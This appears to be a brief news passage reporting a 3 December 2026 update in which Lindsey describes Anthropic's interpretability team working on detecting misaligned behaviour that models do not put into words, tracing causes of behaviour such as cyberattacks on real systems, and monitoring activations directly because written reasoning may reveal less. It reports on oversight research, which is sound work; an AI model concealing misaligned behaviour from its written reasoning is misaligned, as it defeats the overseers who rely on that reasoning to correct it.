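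In the 3 December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now works on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks on real systems. Lindsey adds that the concern that written reasoning may reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.
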